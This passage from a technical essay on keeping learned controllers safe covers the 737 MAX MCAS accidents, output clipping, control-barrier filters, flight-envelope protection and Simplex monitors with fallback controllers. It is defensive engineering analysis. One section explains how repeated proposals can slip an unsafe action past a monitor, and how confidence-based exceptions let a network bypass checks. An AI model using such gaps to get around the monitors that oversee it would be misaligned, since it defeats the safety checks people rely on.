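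The 2.5-degree limit also applied only to a single activation. If the pilots did nothing, MCAS moved the stabiliser once. But pilots normally correct an unwanted pitch change with the electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser back. Using these switches reset MCAS, and five seconds after the pilot released them, it activated again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully undo each movement.

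Suppose instead that the stabiliser starts at zero and the pilot undoes only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees added in each cycle. The stabiliser is 1 degree nose-down after the first cycle and 2 degrees after the second, and it reaches the mechanical stop at 4.2 degrees during the third. If the pilot makes no effective correction, it reaches the stop during the second cycle.

### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight MCAS activated 12 times before the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor after 3 minutes and 40 seconds. They continued to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel and landed safely.

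The following morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The captain kept control by trimming the nose back up after each activation, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The pull needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds, although regulations allow at most 75. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it could move it only 0.8 degrees in that time and needed more than nine seconds to move it the full 2.5 degrees. On the accident flight, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but used the trim switches only after the stabiliser had been moving for ten seconds. On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts nose-down trim. Boeing had disabled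 this function while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling.

The same bad sensor also caused a continuous stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, which the crew had to handle at the same time. Boeing had tested an unwanted activation in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault, so the test pilots faced none of these distractions. The flight crew manual did not describe MCAS, and an alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display.

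Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. According to the preliminary findings, the flight recorder recorded four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but reported that the manual trim did not work.

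Werfelman (2023) reports in *Uncommanded Inputs* that the Ethiopian investigators named "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs as the probable cause. American and French investigators considered this account incomplete. The US National Transportation Safety Board argues in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time.

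Even if the American investigators are right about the crew, that would not excuse the design. If a controller's total authority is limited only by how quickly and fully a startled person undoes its commands, the limit will vary from crew to crew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) evidently agreed, because it required for the aircraft's return to service that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a procedure.

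### What the redesign changed

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months. This is how Boeing changed the limits on MCAS:

| Limit | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | One sensor shows a high angle, in manual flight with flaps up | Both sensors must agree to within 5.5 degrees, and the angle must rise through the threshold |
| Actuator | Horizontal stabiliser | Unchanged |
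| Movement per activation | Up to 2.5 degrees | Unchanged |
| Rate | 0.27 degrees per second | Unchanged |
| Duration | About 9 seconds of movement | Unchanged |
| Repetition | Again 5 seconds after the pilot releases the trim switches | Once, until the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| Total movement | No limit before the mechanical stop | MCAS stops while the pilot can still control pitch with the column alone |

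Boeing limited when MCAS could activate, how often, and how far its movements could add up, but did not change the size or speed of each movement. The pilot can still pause MCAS with the trim switches, and afterwards MCAS has only what remains of its original 2.5 degrees of movement. The sensors differed by about 21 degrees in the first accident and 59 in the second, so the new sensor comparison would have prevented MCAS from activating in both.

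The drawback of this comparison is that MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight if the sensors disagree for longer than a set time. An airliner can do without MCAS because it needs the system only in manoeuvres it rarely performs. But an automatic brake that switches off whenever its sensors disagree may be unavailable in exactly the spray or ice that causes the emergency.

(If the aircraft's electronics detect that one sensor has failed, MCAS continues with the other one. A second fault could then trigger one unwanted activation, but not a series.)

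### Clipping the output

Boeing's engineers could read every rule in MCAS and still misjudged what would happen when it activated repeatedly. A learned controller has no such rules to read, so its limits should sit in separate, conventional code between the network and the actuators. Engineers can then check whether the machine survives the worst sequence of commands the limits permit, which is often much easier than predicting how the network will behave.

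The simplest such code is a clip, which passes on any command within the limits and replaces any other with the nearest permitted value:

u = max(−L, min(L, u_net))

u_net is the network's command, L is the largest permitted command in either direction, and u is the command that reaches the actuator. If L is 3 degrees of steering, a command of 2 degrees passes unchanged and a command of 7 degrees is reduced to 3. A few more lines of code can limit the rate of change or the total command, and engineers can check this code exhaustively.

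However, a fixed clip applies the same limits in every situation. If it permits gentle acceleration on an empty road, where that is harmless, it also permits it at 20 metres per second with a stationary lorry 25 metres ahead, where it would be disastrous. A clip can also ruin a good plan. If the network brakes lightly because it plans to swerve hard around the lorry, and the clip halves the swerve, the car hits the lorry while barely braking. Training the network with the clip in place should make such failures rarer, but does not rule them out.

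### Safety filters and the control-barrier condition

A safety filter adjusts its limits to the situation. It calculates which commands keep the machine inside a set of safe states. If the network's command is not one of them, the filter replaces it with the closest safe command.

Consider a robot arm moving towards a fence, which it must never approach to within half a metre. Let s be its distance from the fence in metres. The safety margin h is then

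h = s − 0.5

The margin is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A filter that acted only when h reached zero would be too late for most machines, so control engineers limit how fast the margin may shrink. The control-barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

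If the controller commands the arm's speed u towards the fence, the margin shrinks at exactly that speed, so dh/dt = −u. The condition becomes

u ≤ α (s − 0.5)

With α set to 2 per second, the arm may move at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres from the fence, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away. At half a metre it must stop. When the arm is 1 metre from the fence, the filter reduces a command of 1.6 metres per second to 1 but leaves a command of 0.7 unchanged. If the network always commands full speed towards the fence, the margin beyond the half-metre stopping point halves about every third of a second but never reaches zero.

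A real filter recalculates its limit at intervals, perhaps a hundred times a second. An arm at 2 metres per second moves 2 centimetres between calculations, so the designer has to add a little to the half metre.

A car can't change its speed instantly, so its margin has to include the stopping distance. Let d be the gap to the obstacle, v the car's speed and b its strongest possible braking, which is 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. The margin is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully now:

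h = d − v² / (2b)

If a is the commanded acceleration, negative for braking, then dh/dt = −v (1 + a/b). Full braking (a = −b) makes this zero, as it should, because the margin already allows for full braking. Putting the expression into the control-barrier condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

a ≤ b (αh/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second the car needs 25 metres to stop, and the limits, in metres per second squared, are:

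| Gap | Margin h | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 | +4 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 | 0 |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 | −4 |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 | −8 |

With α = 1, the filter makes the car start braking gently while it still has 15 metres to spare. Raising α to 2 leaves the network's commands unchanged for longer, but the car then brakes later and more suddenly.

The guarantee depends on the numbers that go into the filter. On a wet road, b is 4. A filter that still uses 8, with α = 2, would let the car accelerate 40 metres from the obstacle, when braking can no longer prevent a crash. The designer could use 4 in all weather, but the car would then have to allow 50 metres on a dry road, where 25 are enough. A filter that relies on a single distance sensor will also enforce the wrong limit if that sensor gives a false reading.

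There may also be no safe command left. If a lorry pulls out 20 metres ahead, the margin is already −5 metres, and the formula requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver. The designer has to decide beforehand what happens in that case, such as braking fully or replacing the controller altogether.

### What a tight bound costs

The easiest way to make a controller's errors harmless is to limit what it can do. For example, designers worried about false alarms might cap the braking system's deceleration. The table uses the dry-road emergency described at the beginning, with the obstacle 40 metres ahead and a driver who does not brake.

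| Cap on deceleration | Result in the real emergency | Speed lost in a one-second false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | Crash at 49 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | Crash at 23 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 6 m/s² | Stops about 3 m short | 22 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | Stops 11 m short | 29 km/h |

A cap of 6 makes false alarms milder and does not worsen the outcome in this emergency, but it would if the obstacle appeared 35 metres ahead. With a cap of 3 in the original emergency, the system does little better than a driver braking alone, who hits the obstacle at 56 km/h. A system this weak is more useful for assisting the driver. If the driver also brakes fully after 1.5 seconds, the impact speed falls to about 28 km/h.

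A filter whose margin measures only stopping distance can also block a swerve that might avoid a crash. When the lorry pulls out 20 metres ahead, full braking in a straight line leads to a crash at about 32 km/h. A swerve with a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared would move the car 3 metres to the side in the second before it reaches the lorry, which may be enough to miss it. But the filter would classify a swerve without full braking as unsafe. Hard braking leaves the tyres less grip for steering, so the filter may make the swerve impossible. The ability to combine braking and steering well is one of the main reasons for using a learned controller.

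The designer can add swerving to the safe set, but then the filter has to check whether the next lane is free, so its code is no longer simple.

### Flight-envelope protection

Airliner designers have argued about this trade-off for decades. Flight-envelope protection is conventional software that prevents a pilot's commands from taking the aircraft beyond its structural and aerodynamic limits. The Airbus A320 was the first airliner with full flight-envelope protection. Its pilots can't override the protection completely, but they can select a control mode with fewer limits. Boeing gave the 777 softer limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying extra force to the controls.

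Supporters point out that a firm limit can let a pilot use more of the aircraft's ability. Few airline pilots have flown a manoeuvre at 2.5 g, the A320's design limit, so they would probably hold back when avoiding another aircraft if they didn't have protection that lets them move the stick all the way at once. When US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, lost both engines after a bird strike in January 2009, the captain could pull the stick fully back during the landing on the Hudson River without risking a stall. According to the American investigators, the protection kept the aircraft below the highest angle of attack that its normal control mode could reach, but still gave the best performance available for its weight and configuration at that moment.

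The standard counterexample to envelope protection is China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 the Boeing 747SP fell into a near-vertical dive after the crew mishandled an engine failure. The pilot pulled out with about 10,000 feet left, at an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit. The manoeuvre damaged the tail, but the aircraft survived. Envelope protection would have prevented the pilot from pulling that hard. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because the protection would have kept it level.

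Airbus has a reasonable point, since preventing a hundred dives is worth more than being able to recover from one, but its argument depends on the protection working when the trouble starts. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in 2009, the speed measurements became inconsistent, probably because ice had blocked the probes. The flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection, and the crew then stalled the aircraft without recognising it. Another A330, Qantas Flight 72, pitched down without a command from the pilots after one of its data units supplied false readings. Software that enforces limits also has authority, so it needs its own limits and sensor checks.

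Boeing's softer limits would be harder to justify for a learned controller. A pilot who pulls unusually hard probably has a reason, but an extreme command from a network may be an error.

### A filter experiment in simulated driving

Accounts of single flights can't show how much a filter usually reduces performance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) provides some measurements from a simulation in which a car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal on limited fuel. Tsai and Hariri deliberately corrupted the route planner's commands and ran each arrangement 108 times.

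| Arrangement | Successful missions | Restricted-zone violations per run | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Prediction of driving safety only | 48% | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| Trajectory-safety check | 40% | 0.41 | 49.6 |
| Switch to a backup driving controller | 44% | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Prediction of driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The three filters that checked only driving safety had no measurable effect on mission success. Each success rate has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the tests could have missed a real loss of ten points. The trajectory-safety check intervened about 50 times per run without improving the result. A filter can protect only what its designers include in the safe set, and the filter that also predicted mission progress did much better because it counted entering a restricted zone or missing a checkpoint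 as unsafe.

The experiment is a weak test of how much filters harm performance. The unfiltered planner already failed in more than half of its missions, so a filter had little good performance to spoil. The planner in the main experiment followed written rules and was not learned. The filters also replaced a rejected command with a cautious standard response, such as slowing down in lane, instead of the nearest safe command. A filter would do more harm to a learned controller that was working well, because each unnecessary intervention would replace a good command with a worse one.

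## How a monitor and a fallback controller work

A safety filter corrects single commands and leaves the learned controller in charge. In the *Simplex architecture*, the monitor instead transfers authority over the actuators to a simpler fallback controller until the danger has passed.

### From chip making to aircraft

Simplex started as a way to replace a machine's control software without switching the machine off. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes the method and applies it to a process that deposits thin films during semiconductor manufacturing. New software often contains errors, so a trusted controller stays ready to take over from it.

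Lui Sha, one of the inventors, generalised the idea in a 2001 article about how to spend a limited development budget on reliable software. One traditional approach, which Butler and Finelli also considered, is to have separately written versions vote. According to Foo's slides on the article, which share its title, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha showed that dividing the budget among versions can make a system more or less reliable. A simple, dependable core that can perform the critical functions on its own matters more than having diverse versions. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

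A learned controller is much like an untested upgrade, except that its testing may never be finished. The standards body ASTM therefore adopted the approach for drones in 2017 as standard F3269. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It gives manufacturers a way to seek approval for an aircraft containing a function that they cannot verify by conventional methods, and it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. A human may be the unverified controller or the fallback, so the same architecture can describe a ground-collision system that supervises a pilot as well as a written rule that supervises a neural network.

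### The components and their assurance level

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind the 2021 edition, which they were helping to write. Four verified components surround the unverified controller:

- An input manager checks the sensor data and passes on only data that the other components may trust.
- The monitor evaluates the behaviour of the machine, the output of the unverified controller, or both.
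- The switch connects one controller at a time to the actuators, as the monitor directs.
- One or more fallback controllers keep the machine in a safe state or bring it back to one.

A monitor that watches only the machine works with any network, because it needs no access to the network's output. A monitor that also checks each command the network proposes can act before a bad command reaches the actuators.

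The monitor must also detect when no command arrives in time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Simplex system built around a small neural network that balances a pendulum upright. The network had to deliver a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest command took 3.98 milliseconds. If a command is late, the monitor gives control to the fallback. The network and the safety software ran on the same chip but in isolated virtual machines, and only the safety software could move the motor, so a crash on the network's side could not disable the fallback.

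The assurance level of the components around a learned controller depends on what that controller does. Aviation engineers grade functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Nagarajan and colleagues write that if the learned controller performs a level A function, the components that bound it need level A assurance. The learned controller itself does not have to reach that level. The fallback may perform less well than the learned controller, for instance by flying more slowly, but it has to work safely everywhere the learned controller may operate.

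Under Simplex, a manufacturer that cannot verify a network with a million weights must therefore verify four smaller things to the same standard instead. This is worthwhile only if those four things stay small.

### The two coverage conditions

A good monitor and a good fallback are of little use if they work in different circumstances. Nagarajan and colleagues describe how a designer should check this. The designer first lists the conditions in which the learned controller is meant to operate, in terms such as speed, control authority and sensor range. At every operating point, two things must then be available:

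- a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable fallback;
- a fallback that can keep the system in a safe state.

If a working monitor or a safe fallback is missing in some situation, the designer has to develop a new one or forbid operation there. Suppose a delivery drone's only fallback is to land immediately. Over a field, the monitor and the fallback may both be adequate. Over a crowded street, the monitor works just as well, but the fallback would land the drone on people, so the drone must not fly there, however reliable its learned controller seems.

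The monitor must also detect misbehaviour early enough to act before the machine leaves the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) distinguishes two limits. The monitor acts when the machine reaches the inner limit. The machine must never cross the outer one, and doing so counts as a failure of the whole system even if the fallback is already in control. The designer's main task is to calculate how far apart the two limits must be.

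### A switching rule for the car

A *switching rule* is the exact condition under which the monitor transfers authority. In the earlier example, a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes in a straight line. The brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the gap to the obstacle reaches the switching threshold. The 2017 edition of F3269 divides this kind of delay into the time to process the sensor data, the time to decide and switch, and the time before the fallback starts to act.

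The learned controller still has authority during the delay, and since nobody has verified it, the designer must assume the worst command it can give. Suppose that conventional code limits its acceleration to 2 metres per second squared. In 0.3 seconds the car then covers

20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.1 metres

and reaches 20.6 metres per second. If the brakes are guaranteed to slow the car by 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes another

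20.6² / (2 × 6) = 35.4 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch when the gap falls to about 41.5 metres. In general, with speed v, delay τ, worst-case acceleration a and guaranteed braking b, it must switch as soon as the gap d satisfies

d ≤ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b)

The guaranteed figure is lower than the 8 metres per second squared that the brakes normally achieve on a dry road, because the tyres may be worn or the car heavily loaded. A threshold based on the normal figure would be 32.6 metres, almost 9 metres shorter.

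Sensor error increases the threshold further. Suppose the distance reading may be 1 metre too long and the speed reading 0.5 metres per second too low. The designer has to assume that both errors occur together, in the unfavourable direction:

| Situation | During the delay | While braking | Distance error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, perfect sensors | 6.1 m | 35.4 m | 0 m | 41.5 m |
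| Dry road, sensor errors | 6.2 m | 37.1 m | 1 m | 44.3 m |
| Wet road (3 m/s²), perfect sensors | 6.1 m | 70.7 m | 0 m | 76.8 m |
| Wet road, sensor errors | 6.2 m | 74.2 m | 1 m | 81.4 m |

Braking matters far more than anything else in the table. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design copes with software failures but may not work after a physical failure, because the damaged machine no longer behaves like the one the designers analysed. If the car has lost half its braking force, a monitor that uses the dry-road threshold of 41.5 metres switches at that distance as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at 52 km/h.

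The rule also shows which speeds are too high for the monitor to cover. Suppose its sensor reliably detects obstacles up to 50 metres away. That range is enough at 20 metres per second on a dry road. On a wet road, even with perfect measurements, the car may travel at no more than about 15.9 metres per second (57 km/h), because at any higher speed the threshold is beyond the sensor's range. The designer has to enforce this speed limit before any emergency begins.

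### Switching too late or too early

If the monitor waits to switch until the gap is 30 metres on a dry road, the car hits the obstacle at 42 km/h with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes all work. If the learned controller was about to swerve successfully, the late switch causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

Switching to the fallback too early wastes performance. If a designer cautiously uses the wet-road threshold of 76.8 metres in all weather, the fallback takes over about 1.8 seconds earlier than necessary on a dry road and stops the car 35 metres short of the obstacle. False alarms also become more common, because many obstacles 70 metres ahead will be out of the way by the time the car arrives. The 2017 edition of F3269 warned manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers, which undermine users' confidence and disrupt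 operations.

The lorry that pulls out 20 metres ahead is as much a problem for this rule as for a safety filter. The car is already outside the recoverable set of a fallback that can only brake, so the rule transfers authority at once and the learned controller cannot try to swerve. The designer can add a swerve to the fallback, which makes the fallback harder to verify, or let the learned controller keep authority when braking cannot help, in which case the Simplex guarantee no longer applies. Either choice may be reasonable, but the designer has to specify it in the switching rule.

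How early the monitor must switch also depends on how well the equations describe the machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a wheeled robot designed to deliver parcels along pavements, which had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Two conventional path-following controllers served as fallbacks, a slower one with a larger recoverable set and a faster one with a smaller set. Calculating the recoverable sets in advance took about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop. Twenty times a second, the monitor predicted where the proposed command would take the robot and switched to a fallback if the predicted state lay outside the recoverable set.

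In a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The researchers reversed the steering command of the main controller in 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then injected faults on the real robot as it drove in circles:

| Look-ahead | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
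|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and the time the motors need to respond, so a rule that was safe in simulation let the real robot go more than 11 metres off course. Making the look-ahead fifteen times as long prevented this, but the monitor then intervened while the robot was still well within its permitted one-metre deviation. Jäger and colleagues found the longer look-ahead by experiment, so the original proof does not cover it. By the formula for failure-free demands, 70 successes put the failure probability below about 4%, assuming the injected faults resemble real ones.

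Finally, the researchers let a neural network drive the robot, having trained it to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The fallback intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, not counting some activations at the start and end that the researchers excluded. The network made no serious errors in these runs, so the fault injections are the stronger evidence. The monitor was fast enough, taking at most 4.1 of the 50 milliseconds available for each of almost 82,000 decisions.

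### Giving control back

*Hand-back* is the return of authority to the original holder after an emergency. If it happens as soon as the switching condition no longer applies, control can jump back and forth between the two controllers.

In the car example, suppose the fallback takes over at 41.5 metres and the brakes take effect immediately. After a tenth of a second the car has slowed to 19.4 metres per second and the gap is 39.5 metres. At this lower speed the threshold is only 39.2 metres, so the monitor returns control. The learned controller accelerates again, and a tenth of a second later the gap is 2.4 metres below the threshold, so the fallback brakes once more. Engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*. It wears out actuators and throws passengers about. In some systems it can also be dangerous, because two controllers that are each stable alone may become unstable when they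 alternate.

The usual remedy is to set separate thresholds for taking control and for returning it. Nesti and colleagues used an index to measure how close their pendulum was to falling. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback takes over at 1, and the network gets control back only when the index has dropped to 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback steadied it almost completely before the network resumed control.

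Jäger and colleagues also required their robot to be well inside the recoverable set before control was handed back. Shrinking this inner region by up to 20%, by their measure, had no systematic effect in simulation, probably because its boundary was already far from the edge of the recoverable set. A designer can therefore tolerate some imprecision in the hand-back threshold if it is far enough from the takeover threshold.

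Alternatively, the monitor can require a waiting time, such as two seconds of safe driving, before handing back control. This prevents chattering even when noisy measurements keep crossing both thresholds. But it also keeps the weaker controller in charge longer than necessary, which could be dangerous for a car that has slowed sharply on a motorway.

Neither remedy deals with the cause of the emergency. If the brakes perform better than guaranteed, the car stops several metres short of the obstacle. At a standstill the threshold is only about 12 centimetres, so the switching rule alone would treat the car as safe and let the learned controller drive again. But a controller that failed to detect the obstacle at 41 metres may still not detect it at 9 metres. The monitor should therefore return control only if the obstacle has gone or the learned controller now detects it. On a small rover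 with a similar safety system, Nesti and colleagues required a person to acknowledge every safety stop before the network could drive again.

Sometimes the fallback should keep control until the flight ends. The 2017 text of F3269 calls this terminal recovery and distinguishes it from temporary recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone project in which leaving the permitted area triggers flight termination. The 2017 text also treats repeated use of the fallback during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not performing properly. A designer could turn this into a rule, for example by making the third intervention in an hour terminal.

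Transfers between two fallbacks need the same care. With a look-ahead of half a second, Jäger and colleagues recorded three violations, all in tests where they let the monitor choose between the two fallbacks. They traced all three to switches to the faster fallback during a recovery.

### Checking one proposal at a time

Many learned planners propose a manoeuvre and, if the monitor rejects it, propose another. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that these repeated proposals can cause a seemingly reliable monitor to fail.

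Suppose that every manoeuvre the network proposes is unsafe, and that the monitor's check wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k proposals is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

The machine carries out the first proposal that passes, so one error is enough. The result depends on how the errors are related:

| Proposals | Same error every time | Independent errors | Worst case |
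|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

A planner that searches through many options can get an unsafe proposal past the monitor just by submitting enough different ones, even if the network is not trying to deceive the monitor. In practice, some proposals will be safe and the monitor's errors will be partly related, so the true figure will usually be lower than in the independent case, but a designer who has measured only the 5% does not know how much lower.

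As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose certifying the whole set of allowed actions before looking at any proposal. Suppose the car's sensors show a gap of 43 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, with possible errors of 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second. The monitor takes the worst combination, a gap of 42 metres at 20.5 metres per second, and calculates that the car could accelerate at up to about 0.77 metres per second squared for the next 0.3 seconds and still stop in time by braking at 6 metres per second squared. No command above that limit can pass, however many the network proposes. With perfect measurements of the same values, the limit would be about 3.4, so the sensor errors reduce performance rather than safety.

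The risk of carrying out an unsafe proposal stays within a given limit for every possible network if and only if the risk that the certified set contains an unsafe action stays within the same limit. Wan and colleagues need two more conditions to extend this mathematical result to the safety of the whole system. The first is a fallback that the designers have already shown to be safe. The second is a no-bypass rule, under which the network can reach the actuators only through the check. An exception such as "skip the check when the network reports high confidence" breaks this rule, because a faulty network may always report high confidence.

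Under these conditions, the probability of an accident during operation is at most

Γ + Σε + η

where Γ is the chance that the true state ever lies outside the range the monitor considers possible, Σε is the total chance over all steps that the calculation of the allowed set goes wrong, and η is the remaining risk in the fallback and the design-time analysis. If the monitor calculates the set by a fixed, correct procedure, ε is zero. The statistical risk then sits mainly in the state estimate, where it is easy to underestimate. If a monitor measures 13 quantities and gives each a range that is right 95% of the time, all 13 ranges are right together only 51% of the time, assuming independent errors.

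The bound does not depend on the network, so a manufacturer can retrain or replace the network without a new safety argument, provided the state estimate, the check and the fallback stay the same. This would remove one of the greatest difficulties with learned controllers, which is that testing otherwise has to start again after every retraining. F3269 lists easier upgrades after certification among its benefits for the same reason.

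This independence requires η to cover even a network that calls on the fallback constantly. Suppose a fallback fails once in 10,000 demands. If the network needs it once in 100 hours, the fallback fails about once in a million hours. If a retrained network needs it every hour, it fails a hundred times as often. A manufacturer that assumed the lower rate of demands would have to recheck that assumption after each retraining.

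Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no monitor can escape. It concerns two states that look similar to the sensors but require different decisions. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 60 metres, for example, the car may drive on if the road is dry but must already be braking if it is wet. Let e be the chance that the monitor wrongly lets the car drive on when the road is wet, and r the chance that it needlessly refuses when the road is dry. Let δ measure how different the sensor data are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if nobody could confuse them. Then

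e + r + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.3 and the designer accepts an e of 1%, the monitor will intervene needlessly at least 69% of the time on a dry road. If the data are identical on wet and dry roads, a monitor that correctly intervenes 99% of the time on a wet road will also intervene at least 99% of the time on a dry one. More measurements help only if they contain information that distinguishes wet roads from dry ones.

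A designer can keep the car away from such states, for example by making it drive more slowly whenever the road might be wet. The monitor can also allow only actions that are safe in both cases, and transfer control to the fallback if there are none. The designer cannot rely on the monitor to resolve the ambiguity during the emergency.

### A verified fallback with a mistaken view

The car's switching rule uses the distance to the obstacle, which in many cars comes from a neural network. If the network misses the obstacle, the monitor never switches to the fallback. If it overestimates the distance by 20 metres, the monitor switches when the true gap is 21.5 metres, and the car crashes at 56 km/h. Both failures can happen even if an engineer has proved that the code in the monitor and the fallback is correct.

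F3269 requires the input manager to check unverified data for consistency before the verified components can use it. Nesti and colleagues went further by limiting their rover's monitor and fallback to lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances directly. Only the unverified components used the camera. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

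Perception Simplex, an earlier system for road vehicles, works similarly. A conventional algorithm searches the lidar data for obstacles, and its designers have derived the conditions under which it is certain to find one. For detection to be certain, an obstacle at distance x must be at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With made-up values of 0.01 for k and 0.1 metres for b, the algorithm is certain to detect a tyre 0.6 metres high only within 50 metres. Under the switching rule above, the car could drive at up to 72 km/h on a dry road and up to 57 km/h on a wet one.

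The algorithm cannot tell what an obstacle is or which lane it occupies, so Perception Simplex tends to brake for objects beside the road that the car would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is meant to reduce these false alarms by letting the verified and learned layers exchange information in both directions.

When the learned layer proposes an unsafe plan, the safety layer sends back the constraint, such as the position of the obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. The proof assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe plan, so repeated proposals do not cause the problem that Wan and colleagues describe.

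Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use results from the learned layer only if they come from functions that neither feed into the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. Lane detection qualifies, in their view, and the safety layer uses it to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores those further away. A learned step that prepares images for the obstacle detector does not qualify, because one fault there could mislead both the detector and the safety layer meant to catch its errors.

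The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator by making the learned driver act as if an obstacle were not there. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's own lane and ten with it in the next lane:

| Design | Collisions, own lane | Routes completed, next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

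The car did not hit the obstacle in the next lane under any design, so lane information removed most of the needless stops without causing a collision. However, ten runs without a collision are, on their own, compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%. The learned driver in this simulator could not accept constraints, so the researchers tested the replanning link in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes. They have not yet tested both links together.

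The safety proof assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles either stand still or move away from the car. In the simulations, the lanes were always correct, the weather was clear, and the lidar measured twice a second. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between measurements, so the delay in a switching rule would have to include this half-second gap.

The assumption about lanes is the most debatable. Bansal and colleagues compare it to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. That is true, but relying on the learned layer's lane boundary also creates a new way to fail. If the learned layer misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, Synergistic Simplex may ignore the obstacle as belonging to another lane, whereas Perception Simplex still brakes for it.

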